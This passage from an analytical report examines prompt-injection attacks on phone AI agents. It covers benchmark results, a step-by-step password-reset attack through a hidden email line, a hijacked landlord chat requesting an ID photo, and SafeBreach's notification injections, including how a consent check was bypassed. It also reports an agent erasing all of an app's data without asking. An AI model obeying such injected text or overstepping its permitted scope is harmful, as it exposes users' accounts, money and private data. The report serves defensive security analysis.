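Deivasigamani and colleagues also recorded how often the agent took at least one unauthorized step towards the attacker's goal and how often it completed that goal. The averages over all routes were:

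| Framework and model | Adopted the instruction | Took an unauthorized step | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma4:31B | 0.922 | 0.889 | 0.822 |
| MobileRun, Qwen3.6:35B | 0.578 | 0.561 | 0.544 |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma4:31B | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6:35B | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.150 |

Agents that adopted the injected instruction usually completed it. The exception was Mobile-Use with Qwen, which adopted it in 13 of 40 trials and completed it in six. Many cells had only five trials, so the individual percentages are rough, but the gap between the best and worst combinations is too large to be chance.

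### An attack that scoping would block

For eight of the nine routes, the attacker wanted the agent to open Android's Settings app and report the build number. The researchers chose this goal because it is harmless and easy to check. The goal also affects how the results apply to scoped agents, because none of the users' tasks needed Settings.

Suppose the user had permitted only the calendar app. If the phone applied the strict rule described earlier, which admits only target apps to the agent's display, Settings would not open there and the attack would fail whatever actions the model attempted. The completion rates of 15% to 82% therefore don't apply to scoped agents, whose rate for this goal should be close to zero. Most of the unauthorized steps would also fail, since they led towards Settings.

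The adoption rates may also apply to scoped agents, though this is an inference because Deivasigamani and colleagues did not test them. The model adopts an instruction when it reads it, before it tries anything that Android could refuse, so narrower permissions should not change the rate. If the instruction in the grocery list had been to delete the list or share it with a stranger, a scoped agent that adopted it could have carried it out. Adoption is an estimate of compliance in the earlier formula.

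The estimate could be off in either direction. Looking up a build number seems harmless, and a model that does it might still refuse to pay a stranger. But a detour to Settings during a calendar task is odd, and an extra tap in the same app might seem less suspicious. The hidden label probably wouldn't reach an agent that works only from screenshots.

Two details in the study are closer to what a scoped agent would face. The sample text on the web page contained instructions to look up the build number and then press "Accept", although the user had asked for a summary before accepting anything. An agent limited to the browser could still press that button. Attacks through the ninth route, MobileRun's stored guide, had different goals, such as sending out information the agent had read. They succeeded in all 20 trials, and an agent with access only to Gmail could still misuse Gmail. But a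 stranger can't alter that guide by posting a review or sending a message, so this route is much harder to use.

### Attacks that stay inside the app

An attacker who knows that agents are scoped will choose a goal within the permitted app, and there is some evidence that this does little to reduce the attacker's chance of success. In earlier experiments, seven phone agents attempted 58 tasks in an emulator, where the only text altered was text that an ordinary third party could have written in real apps. Carefully written text misled the agents 28.8% of the time on average. Attacks meant to make them press the wrong thing succeeded 34.9% of the time and attacks meant to make them abandon the task 43.1%, but attacks meant to make them navigate elsewhere succeeded only 8.5% of the time. Scoping would therefore have removed the kind of attack that was already least likely to work.

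MobileRun's agents, by contrast, readily switched to Settings. The earlier experiments used older models, such as GPT-4o, and agents that rarely moved between apps. As agents get better at tasks that span several apps, they may also become easier to lure out of an app, which would make scoping more valuable.

The same experiments showed that an attack needs little effort. A bare "Click here!" misled agents 9.8% of the time. Adding the user's likely goal, as in "Click here to enable the delete function", raised this to 24.8%, close to the rate for the carefully written text. People use a shopping app for only a few purposes, so an attacker can guess the goal without knowing the user.

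In one case, a user asked an agent to delete a single recipe from a recipe app. The agent read a planted message saying the task was infeasible, concluded that the app was broken, and erased all of the app's data through the phone's settings without asking the user. Limiting the agent's access to the recipe app would have kept it out of the settings.

In MobileWorldSafety, Chen and colleagues tested more serious goals on newer models. They built 142 tasks in 13 real Android apps and checked the final state of the phone, for example whether an email had gone to the attacker's address. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried it out fully or in part, and excluded runs where the agent never reached the hostile text.

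| Model | Attack success rate | User's task completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 40.4% | 47.2% |

The last two are small models trained specifically to operate screens. They failed to reach the hostile text in 36 and 53 of the 142 tasks, compared with 12 for Gemini 3 Pro, so their lower rates are not clear evidence of better judgement. The tasks in which they did reach the text may have been the simpler ones.

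These results are more relevant to scoped agents than the build-number trials are, because an agent can email an attacker without leaving the mail app and spread a malicious link without leaving a chat app. However, the agents were free to move between apps, so a scope would have stopped some of the attacks. Attacks delivered by mail and text message worked consistently well against the four general-purpose models, perhaps because the models give some authority to messages addressed to the user. Attacks aimed at the user's money succeeded much more often against Gemini 3 Pro than against the others.

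Chen and colleagues also tried the simplest defence, an added instruction telling the model to distrust what it reads in apps. Attack success fell from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Part of this drop came from agents that gave up, as runs in which the agent resisted the attack but then failed to finish the user's task rose from 2 to 20 for Qwen3.5 and from 5 to 19 for Gemini 3 Flash.

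### Rates for current frontier models

Newer models do far better, at least in their developers' published results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. The test has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating computer screens. Gray Swan chose the 1,804 attacks from public competitions, picking ones that had worked against many models. The figures give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of tries.

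| Model | One try | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Most other frontier models | – | 24% to 53% |

Operating screens is the most relevant area for phone agents, and it was Fable 5.1's weakest. Attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases within 15 tries, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in tool use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a successor, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November, so these figures are one version old.

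Resistance to prompt injection improved quickly over 2026. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a screen in tests published in February, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In coding, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. The article also cites OpenAI's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

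Single-attempt attacks succeeded 150 to 800 times as often against the open-weight models in *Not an A11y* as against Fable 5.1 in the Gray Swan test. Much of that gap probably comes from differences between the tests, not the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, looked several times safer in one test than in another, even without safeguards. In MobileWorldSafety, attacks on it succeeded 47.5% of the time. In Anthropic's own browser test, where the attacker could adapt and had 100 attempts per environment, 13.8% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 1.9% with the newest ones.

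Attack success rates also change when the attacks change. The Decoder reports a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts in the Gray Swan test. The later system card gives 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results. A low success rate for known attacks is weaker evidence about how a model will handle new ones.

None of Anthropic's environments is a phone, and the company has an interest in favorable results, although Gray Swan ran the comparison. It is also unclear which Gemini model operates apps on Android phones, so the figures for Gemini 3 Pro (66.9%) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.2%) are not estimates for Google's feature. Still, the fact that open-weight agents obeyed injected text half the time doesn't mean that a current assistant does.

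### Google's list of harms and safeguards

Google says in its instructions for screen automation that injected text might make Gemini place an order without the user's confirmation, change the delivery address or other details in an app, or send messages through an app's chat. All three happen within a permitted app, so limiting which apps Gemini can use does not address them.

Google lists four safeguards:

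- Gemini may hand over to the user for passwords, payment details, sign-ins, new accounts and the final step of a transaction.
- It aims to ask for confirmation before it sends messages or changes details such as an address.
- It has safeguards to recognize prohibited tasks and decline them.
- It should keep to the apps and actions that are relevant to the task.

The first two safeguards closely match the three harms. An order should trigger a handover, and a new address or a message should trigger a request for confirmation. Their reliability depends on whether separate software or the model itself decides when to trigger them. Injected text can't prevent separate software from stopping the agent at the payment page, but it may mislead the model, as Zhang and colleagues warned. Google's wording is consistent with either design.

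The third safeguard is aimed mainly at users who ask for something harmful, so it helps little when the request is innocent and the hostile text is in a review. Android can enforce the fourth safeguard's limit on apps, but judging which actions are relevant requires understanding the task. In the headphone example, adding a travel case would seem relevant to most people too.

Google does not promise that these safeguards will work. It calls monitoring the most important protection and tells users to be "extra watchful" when a mistake would matter. It also tells them, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including unexpected purchases. But watching every step removes much of the benefit of a feature whose main attraction is that it works in the background.

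Google has also said that it is building new defences into Android against prompt injection, similar to those for Chrome's automatic browsing. Anthropic describes one such defence for its own products, which uses two programs. One checks incoming content for text that looks like an instruction, and the other blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. A program that blocks actions could protect a scoped phone agent where the limit on apps does not, for example by refusing any change of address that the user didn't mention.

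### When attackers can try again

A low success rate per attempt protects less than it seems to if attempts are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The 4.1% attack success rate against Fable 5.1 within 15 tries on computer screens corresponds to about 0.28% per try. At that rate, an attacker has a 24% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and about a 50% chance within 250.

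The formula tends to overstate the danger because it treats attempts as independent, when a model that has resisted one trick may resist similar ones every time. For Opus 4.6, where attacks succeed 17.8% of the time on one try, the formula predicts a 98% chance of success after 20 tries. The measured rate after 200 tries was 78.6%, which is still more than four times the rate for one try.

Attackers have two cheap ways to get more attempts. They can buy the same phone, test reviews on the same assistant with their own account, and post only one that works. That review may succeed far more often than the average attack in a benchmark. They can also reach many people at once. Anthropic's system card gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which threatens every agent that summarizes it. If 10,000 agents read the same review and 0.28% obey it, 28 users on average get a changed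 order, whether or not the attempts are independent. With the invented loss of €60 per wrong order, that comes to €1,680, or €168 if nine in ten users notice the mistake before they pay.

For the individual user, though, a robust model greatly reduces the expected loss. The earlier worked example assumed that hostile text appeared in one task in 1,000 and that the agent obeyed it 20% of the time. If compliance falls to 0.28%, the expected loss under full accessibility control drops from €1.00 per task to €0.014. That is close to the €0.012 expected with the weaker model and a grant limited to rides and groceries. With both the better model and the narrow grant, the expected loss is less than €0.0002 per task.

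These figures are based on the assumption that hostile text is rare and nobody is targeting the user. An attacker who does target the user can keep sending messages to an app the agent reads. A shop can delete a suspicious review and close the account that posted it, but a messaging app usually keeps delivering messages until the user blocks the sender. A user who relies on the agent to read messages may not notice them.

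## Messengers, wallets and mail: when one permitted app is enough

On Android, the user approves an agent's access app by app, but the number of approved apps is a poor guide to how much the agent can do. A pizza app lets it contact a restaurant and charge a stored card, while a messenger lets it write to all the user's contacts under the user's name.

To judge the risk of permitting an app, it helps to ask what the agent could read in it, whom it could contact, what it could spend, and whether the user could undo the result. The answers below describe typical accounts, and individual apps differ.

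| App | What the agent could read | Whom it could reach | What it could spend | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Years of private chats and photos | Every contact and group | Nothing, unless the app includes payments | Rarely, once someone has read the message |
| Mail | Contracts, receipts, login codes, password-reset links | Anyone with an email address | Nothing directly, but it may open the way to accounts with saved cards | Deleted mail often, sent mail hardly ever |
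| Payment app | Balance, past payments, payees | Anyone who can receive a payment | The balance and any linked card or account, up to the app's limits | Sometimes, through a dispute or if the recipient agrees |
| Crypto wallet | Holdings and past transfers | Any address on the network | Everything in the wallet | Almost never, once the network confirms the transfer |
| Browser | Any web page, including sites where the user is logged in | Any website | Whatever those sites allow | Depends on the site |

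Allowing the browser also allows every website. A user who leaves a shop's app off the list but allows the browser has still given the agent access to the shop's website, where they may be logged in. Just opening a page can leak data, because the agent can put private text in the web address it requests, where the site's operator can read it. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of such leaks, reports that sandboxing an agent helps little when web requests are part of its job. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless because the leak had happened in a tool call.

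### Impersonation, password resets and one-time codes

People usually judge whether a message is genuine by the sender's name, the number and the earlier conversation. A message that an agent sends from the user's account passes all three checks. The agent can also read the earlier conversation, so it could mention a shared holiday before asking the user's sister for €300. The money would come from the sister's account, so a spending limit on the user's phone would not stop the payment.

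With mail, the attacker can go after the user's other accounts. A password reset might work like this:

1. An attacker who knows the user's email address asks an online shop to reset the password for that address.
2. The shop emails a reset link to the user.
3. The attacker sends another email, with a hidden line telling AI assistants to forward the shop's latest message to a "support" address.
4. The user asks the agent to go through the inbox. The agent reads both emails, obeys the hidden line and forwards the link.
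5. The attacker opens the link, chooses a new password and places orders with the saved card.

The agent never leaves the mail app. If the shop also asks for a one-time code, the attacker can't get past step 5 unless the code arrives somewhere the agent can read it.

Models may be more cautious with login codes than with other content. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents with simulated mail, chat, banking and travel tools. Injected instructions rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing a login code to a stranger. But a complete ban on handling codes would also block legitimate tasks, such as one in the *AOHP* benchmark for phone agents (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where the agent has to wait for a text message from a bank and copy the login code into a note.

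### Apps inside an app

Some messengers include many other services. WeChat hosts mini-programs, small apps that run inside it without separate installation. People use them to order food, hail taxis and pay bills. WeChat also has its own payment service.

Android treats WeChat's chat, wallet and mini-programs as one app with one name and one signing certificate. A user who lets an agent operate WeChat to answer a message therefore also lets it operate the wallet and every mini-program. Android's strict rule, which keeps other apps off the agent's display, doesn't prevent this because the agent never leaves WeChat. Only Tencent or the assistant itself could separate access to the chat from access to the wallet.

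### Five small apps or one messenger

Suppose one user permits five apps, for rides, groceries, coffee, food delivery and cinema tickets, and another permits only a messenger. In the five apps, the worst likely outcomes are a wrong order, a wasted ride or a changed address, and the agent can write only to drivers, couriers and customer service. With the invented losses from the earlier worked example, the worst single action costs €60 in any of the five apps and €1,000 in the messenger. Even one bad order in each of the five apps would cost only €300 in total.

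The messenger also makes it easier to target a particular person, because an attacker can write to them directly. In a grocery app, the attacker has to guess which product that person will look at.

Some seemingly harmless coffee and shopping apps sell gift cards, which a thief can resell for cash. A ride app's history shows where the user lives and when they are usually out. For most people, permitting the messenger still gives the agent more power, but users comparing apps should judge each one by its most powerful function rather than its category.

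### "Reply to my landlord"

A user asks an agent to reply to their landlord and permits it to use only the messenger, and only for this task. App permissions can hardly be narrower. The agent needs to read the landlord's messages, perhaps check another chat to find out when the heating broke, and send a reply.

Suppose someone has taken over the landlord's account. The latest message asks when the plumber can come and adds that the tenant's assistant should attach a photo of the tenant's ID "for the file", which is something landlords do ask for. The agent finds the photo in an old chat with the tenant's employer and sends it. The attack needed only the ability to read chats and send a message, which the task also required. Limiting the agent to messaging the landlord would not have helped, because the attacker was using the landlord's account.

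To answer the question about the plumber, the agent needs the chat with the landlord, but probably not the chat with the employer. If it could read only the landlord chat, it could not find the photo. The attacker could still get anything in that chat, or get the agent to agree to something on the user's behalf, such as a higher rent. Android's list of target apps can't restrict the agent to one conversation, so the messenger would have to offer that limit.

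The risk also depends on how much the user's request specifies. "Tell my landlord I'm home on Tuesday at ten" specifies both the action and the content. "Answer my landlord's question" leaves the content open, and "do what my landlord asks" leaves the action open as well. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks this way in *AutoDojo* and found that attacks work best when the user leaves the action open. Against GPT-4o-mini without defences, a standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on such tasks, compared with 43% and 64% in the two more specific groups. Users can therefore lower the risk by specifying more of the task, although the agent then saves them less work.

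### Restricting an agent's tools in advance

AgentDojo gives some idea of how often a task and an attack need the same powers. It has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a tool filter as one defence. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model chooses the tools that the user's request will need. For "summarize my emails", it might keep the tool for reading mail and drop the one for sending it.

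Without defences, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in about 48% of cases. With the filter, this fell to 7.5%. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that many user tasks only require reading, while the attacks require sending or changing something. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack.

If the filter blocked every attack outside that 17% and made no difference within it, the success rate would be about 0.17 × 48%, or 8%. The measured 7.5% is close to this, which is consistent with the filter reducing the agent's authority without making the model any better at resisting instructions. The match could be partly luck, since the model sometimes keeps too many tools or too few.

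Debenedetti and colleagues describe three other situations in which the filter fails:

- The agent can't choose its tools in advance because it has to read something first to find out what the task involves.
- The user gives the agent several tasks in one session, and injected text tells it to wait for a task that comes with the right tools.
- The attacker only wants to change the answer. A hotel's listing might persuade the agent to recommend that hotel, which requires no additional tool.

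AgentDojo's tools are also much narrower than apps. Reading mail and sending mail are separate tools, but Android's permission for a mail app covers both. A filter that chose between whole apps would have left the sending tool available in every task that involved reading mail. The 7.5% is therefore a result of limiting actions, and a list of permitted apps would probably do worse.

### Later tests of tool restriction

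Later work confirms that restricting tools stops most attacks, but findings differ on how much it interferes with the user's tasks. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) rescored AgentDojo's published runs on 76 of the tasks. The filter reduced attack success from 45.7% to 6.5%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of the tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it.

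*PromptArmor* (2025) reports a much less favourable result from a rerun of the same filter. Attacks succeeded 0.79% of the time, but the agent completed only 18.8% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 64.3% without a defence. Shavit's figure for the filtered agent under attack was 56.1%. Perhaps the model in the PromptArmor test removed many tools that the tasks needed.

Task completion under attack is an imperfect measure on AgentDojo because, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, some of the injected text overwrites information the agent needs. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the attack may have replaced the bill's contents, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't pay it. This problem affects agents with and without a filter, so it does not explain a drop from 64% to 19%.

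The filter does badly when tasks are less predictable. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to change its plan. Even without an attack, the filtered agents completed between a few percent and about 15% of the tasks, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini without any defence completed 46.7%. Many phone errands are probably more like AgentDyn's tasks than AgentDojo's, since an agent that finds a restaurant closed, for example, has to change its plan.

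Separating reading from sending can be very effective, even without choosing new tools for each task. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a test of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in which a single agent obeyed 649 of 22,899 injected instructions. The researchers then split the work between two agents, so that the one that read the mail could not send any. With no other change, only two of the 649 attacks still worked. Some of the other 647 might have failed on a second try anyway, since the researchers had selected attacks that worked once, but this is unlikely to account for nearly all of them. One scenario was summarizing emails, which requires no sending. The split should help less when the user wants a reply, because the second agent still has to act on what the first one read.

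Most of this evidence comes from older models. When Shavit ran a small trial with GPT-5.2, the model followed none of the 20 injected instructions, so a restriction had nothing to prevent. None of these experiments used phone apps.

### Limits on actions

Permission to use an app need not cover everything the app can do. A messenger could let the agent write only to certain people, and a bank could ask for a fingerprint before each payment, though each such limit leaves some attacks open.

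| Limit | Attack it stops | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipients | Sending private chats or money to a stranger | Harmful content sent to the right person, or to an attacker using that person's account |
| Spending cap | One large payment | Many small payments, if the cap applies to each one separately, and any harm that costs no money |
| Draft without send | A message that goes out before the user has seen it | A misleading draft that the user sends after a quick look |
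| App-defined functions | Use of any other part of the app | Misuse of a permitted function, such as sending a message |
| Biometric confirmation held by the bank or wallet | A payment that the agent makes alone | A payment to the wrong account that the user confirms, and anything that isn't a payment |

**Fixed recipients.** Shavit tested a general version of this limit. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the tools the agent may use and, where the request makes them clear, the values it may enter, such as an email's recipient. Ordinary program code then checks every action against the plan, so injected text cannot persuade a model to approve an action at this step.

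Limiting tools alone reduced attack success from 45.7% to 9.6%, and adding limits on values reduced it to 4.3%. But the stricter version also flagged something in 33% of harmless tasks, up from 16%. Shavit reduced this to 25% by letting the agent look up the user's own data without a check. Opening web pages still required a check, because a web address can carry data out.

These figures come from replaying old logs, not from running agents under the limits. They may overstate both the protection and the inconvenience, because a blocked agent might have found another way to carry out the attack or finish the user's task.

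In 61% of the plans' steps, the request did not determine any values, so the code had nothing to compare. "Reply to my landlord" determines the recipient but not the message, so the code could check only the recipient.

ROPE, the defence that Ma, Xiao and colleagues propose, checks where a value came from when the user hasn't specified it. If the user asks the agent to send a summary back to Lily, the agent may take her address from an email that the mail system has confirmed is hers, but may not use one that appears only on a web page. In tests on AgentDyn with four models, at most 0.3% of attacks succeeded. GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of the tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% without it and 18.3% or less with each of three other defences that constrain an agent's actions.

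ROPE does not restrict what a message says when the user leaves the wording to the agent. It also isn't designed to stop attacks that mislead the user through the agent's reply, and injected text may still steer the agent to the wrong choice among several accepted values. The ID photo in the landlord example could get past ROPE if its rules were as loose for attachments as for wording.

ROPE would also be hard to use with an agent that reads screenshots. The method requires the platform to label each piece of text with its confirmed source, and Ma and colleagues treat unlabeled text as untrusted. A screenshot has no such labels, so the messenger would have to pass its messages to the agent as structured data, with a confirmed sender for each.

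A spending cap reduces the loss from an attack but doesn't make an attack less likely. It should cover total spending as well as individual payments, because ten payments under a €30 per-payment limit can still add up to €300. A user can create a simple cap by giving the agent a prepaid card or a separate crypto wallet that holds only €50. Even an attacker who fully controls the agent can't spend more than that balance. The cap doesn't protect other people's money, for example if the agent sends a message that persuades the user's sister to pay.

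**Draft without send.** In the landlord example, the user would see the ID photo in the draft before sending it. They would be less likely to notice that, in the middle of a long, polite paragraph, the agent had agreed to pay for the plumber. Drafts work best for short messages to people the user knows well. Reviewing them takes time, and the protection disappears if the user gets used to pressing Send without reading.

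With Android's AppFunctions, a bank could offer agents a function that shows the balance and none that transfers money. An agent with access only to that function could not make a transfer, whatever instructions it read. A messenger could offer functions for reading one conversation and preparing a reply to it, removing much of the danger in the landlord example. The protection depends on how narrowly the developer defines each function. A general "send message" function would leave the agent nearly as powerful as it is now.

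Biometric confirmation is a stronger check than a handover that depends on the model's judgement, because an agent can't supply the user's fingerprint and injected text can't remove the bank server's requirement for one. The confirmation prompt should appear on the user's own screen and show the amount and the payee.

The bank's confirmation check is less useful when the user has left the payment details to someone else. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the landlord's latest bill for €900, and an attacker has replaced the account number in the bill. The bank asks the user to confirm a payment of €900. The user expects that amount and may not know the landlord's account number, so they approve the payment to the attacker with their fingerprint. Orders charged to a card stored in a shop's app might not trigger the bank's check.

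The limits work better together. In the landlord example, the agent could read one conversation, draft replies only to that contact and leave sending to the user. An attacker would then need to get something harmful into a reply that the user reads and approves. This is still possible, but much harder than getting an agent with access to the whole messenger to send a photo.

### Aura and AOHP

Two research systems for phones include controls of this kind. One is Aura, which Zou and colleagues propose as an alternative to the design of the Doubao phone. In Aura, a central agent interprets the user's request and passes parts of it to smaller agents, one for each app. These agents call defined functions instead of pressing buttons. A separate component checks who is asking, filters incoming text and compares risky actions with the user's request.

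Zou and colleagues tested Aura on 45 high-risk tasks. It failed on two (4.4%), while the two versions of Doubao failed on 19 and 18. Aura completed 94% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 74% and 77% for Doubao, in about a sixth of the time.

The comparison provides little evidence about narrower permissions. Only ten of the 45 tasks involved prompt injection, and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. The other 35 tested judgement about things like offensive content and private information. In one, a user asked the agent to forward a memo that contained a passcode and a note not to share it. Doubao sent the passcode, while Aura blocked the message after a language model compared it with the note. An agent with narrow permissions that included sending messages could have made Doubao's mistake just as easily.

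Aura also used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and ran on a simulated phone with imitation app functions. Zou and colleagues did not switch off its defences one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They also acknowledge a weakness that applies to restricting which apps an agent can use. The central agent has no access to the raw content inside an app, so it may approve an instruction such as "post a comment" without any information about what the comment will endorse. They leave that check to each app's own agent.

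AOHP is a modified version of Android that lets an agent use private data without reading it. When a card number appears on the screen, the agent receives only a placeholder. To pay, it requests that a trusted part of the system fill in the real number, and the user has to approve the payment. An attacker who takes over the agent should therefore be unable to get the card number from it.

Zhao and colleagues checked this with a payment app they built for the test, in which they marked the sensitive fields. AOHP passed all five checks, which included hiding account details, allowing ordinary actions without extra approval and requiring consent for transfers. These checks show that the mechanism works as designed in one cooperative app. They do not measure an attack success rate, and Zhao and colleagues did not compare AOHP with a phone that differed only in having broader permissions.

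To isolate the effect of narrower permissions, researchers would have to test the same model on the same phone with the same tasks and attacks, changing only what the agent may do. The OpenClaw test comes close to this for mail, but neither Aura's results nor AOHP's include such a comparison for phone apps.

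## How effects spread beyond the permitted apps

A list of permitted apps limits where an agent can tap, but not what those taps cause. When an agent orders groceries, a courier drives to the user's home and a bank moves money, even though the agent never opened a map or a banking app. The user wants these effects, but harmful ones can spread beyond the permitted app in much the same way.

Codex is an OpenAI coding agent that can also operate apps on a computer. According to OpenAI's guide to the agent, app approvals determine which apps Codex may use, while separate settings control whether it can read files, edit them or run commands. Approving only a calculator therefore does not restrict what Codex may do to the user's files.

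On a phone, effects can spread past the permitted apps in six main ways:

- A link in a permitted app opens another app.
- The agent carries text from one target app into the next.
- The assistant saves something false in its long-term memory.
- The assistant schedules an action for later.
- The assistant uses another feature that has its own permissions.
- A person acts on something the agent wrote or said.

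Security researchers have demonstrated most of these on Gemini, although they attacked a different feature from Computer Control.

### SafeBreach's attacks through notifications

On Android, Gemini can read out a user's notifications and reply to them. Anyone who can send the user a message can therefore get text to the assistant. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes how Or Yair, a researcher at the security company, used such messages to inject instructions. The attacks needed no malicious app on the phone. The user only had to ask Gemini about new notifications and, for most of the attacks, give a short reply.

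| What happened | What Gemini used | Would blocking other apps on the agent's display stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The phone joined a Zoom meeting and streamed the user's video | A tool for opening links | Yes, if the link opened on that display and Zoom was not a target app |
| Windows in the user's home opened | The connection to Google Home | No |
| Gemini stored a false name for the user, "Danny" | Long-term memory | No |
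| Gemini created a task to read recent messages every day at 8 pm | Scheduled actions | No |
| Gemini announced a message that the named contact never sent | Its spoken reply | No |

SafeBreach says an attacker could operate other home devices, including boilers and lights. The Zoom demonstration was partly staged, because a local server replaced the trusted website that forwarded the phone to Zoom. A real attacker would have needed to control such a website.

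In earlier research, *Invitation Is All You Need*, SafeBreach hid instructions in Google Calendar invitations and used them to open windows and start Zoom video. Google then blocked injected text from triggering other tools, whether immediately or after a later reply from the user. Yair's first attempts to bypass this defence all failed. He eventually succeeded by having the user answer a question that seemed harmless, which Google's check registered as consent to an action. This also gave him access to memory and recurring tasks, which the calendar attacks had never changed.

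SafeBreach reported the findings to Google on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier, a program that screens text for attacks, had mitigated the attacks SafeBreach found. SafeBreach published its account on 3 June 2026. According to The Hacker News, there is no evidence that anyone used the technique in a real attack. SafeBreach published demonstrations without success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the attacks worked even before the improvements.

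These attacks targeted the notification feature, not a Computer Control session. The first phones with screen automation came out four months after Google's fix. A notification on the user's own screen should not reach the agent during a session, and an attacker cannot use a misleading conversation with Gemini to answer the system's dialog for access to an app. However, some later confirmations take place in the chat, where a similar deception might work if Google's current classifier missed it.

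For a scoped agent, Gemini's other powers matter more than the particular trick. The assistant that reads a restaurant's menu during a session belongs to a product that can also store memories, schedule tasks and control devices in the user's home. Google does not explain in its instructions for screen automation whether text from a session can trigger those features. If it can, a malicious line of text in a coffee app could lead to most of the outcomes in the table.

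### Links that open another app

Android apps often open one another. Tapping an address may open a map, and tapping a meeting link may open Zoom. Under full accessibility control, the agent can follow the link and continue in the new app. With scoped access, Computer Control can block the new app, and Android's source code shows how.

The developer Ramin, in *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, wrote three rules for what may open on the agent's display. Besides the strict rule and the older, permissive one described earlier, there was a middle rule that admitted the target apps and any program without an icon in the phone's app menu. Ramin, in *Update ComputerControl Activity policy*, removed this middle rule. Under the strict rule, a session works as follows:

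1. The assistant names its target apps when it requests the session. The system rejects the request if the list includes the permission controller or an app that has no normal way to start.
2. The system creates the virtual device and sets it to block all apps by default.
3. It adds an exemption for each target app.
4. If a link tries to open a screen belonging to any other app, Android finds no exemption and blocks it.

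The older rule instead uses the exemptions as a blocklist, and the permission controller is the only entry. According to a code comment, this is the "legacy policy" and Google should remove it once the strict rule has rolled out. utzcoz also found a notice that Android can show when it blocks a screen during a session.

The strict rule has an exception in at least one version of the code, a copy kept by the e Foundation, which develops the Android version /e/OS. In that copy, the assistant can ask the system to launch an app that it did not name at the start, and the system then adds the app to the exemptions. A link in a menu could not use this exception by itself, because the request has to come from the assistant, but injected text might cause the model to make the request.

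The exception should be removed once users consent to each target app separately, according to a code comment beside it. *VirtualDeviceManager*, an Android Developers reference page updated in September 2026, now requires such consent for every combination of app and assistant and forbids automation of any app missing from Google's current list. Google's stated reason for the exception therefore no longer applies, but the page does not mention whether the code has been removed.

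If the exception remains, an assistant could still add an app that the user approved for an earlier task. A session limited to the messenger could then expand to include the wallet. A short list of apps for each session would protect the user less than it appears to, because a manipulated assistant could lengthen it.

Even the strict rule has no effect on links that open inside the permitted app. Many messengers and shopping apps show web pages in a built-in browser, which Android treats as part of the app. An agent that follows such a link can leak private text in the web address, just as it could in a separate browser.

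When an app cannot open on a virtual device's display, Android may block the launch or move it to the phone's main display, according to Komsiyski's *Add policy to skip the BlockedAppStreamingActivity*. If a launch from the agent's display were moved this way, the agent could not tap anything in the new app, but the app would still open in front of the user. That might be enough for an attacker if the link makes Zoom join a meeting automatically. The code does not show whether Computer Control ever moves a launch this way.

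Blocking can also interrupt ordinary tasks. A shop might send the user to a banking app to confirm a payment, and under the strict rule that app cannot open unless it is on the list. The user then has to take over, which is inconvenient but probably the right outcome for a payment.

Launch blocking works because Android handles every app launch on the agent's display. But saving a memory does not open an app, a connected service can act without showing anything on the display, and a human recipient acts on a different device. Android would therefore have no opportunity to stop these effects, even if it enforced the strict rule perfectly.

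### Text carried between target apps

Harm can also spread between apps that the user has permitted for the same session. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the restaurant a friend recommended in a group chat and book a ride there. The agent reads the chat, keeps the restaurant's address in its context (the text and images the model is working from), and types the address into the ride app.

If a stranger in the group has posted a false address for the restaurant, the agent may enter that address in the ride app instead of the real one. The stranger might also have claimed that only the most expensive type of car can reach the restaurant. Android has nothing to block, because the user has permitted both apps and the agent opens no others.

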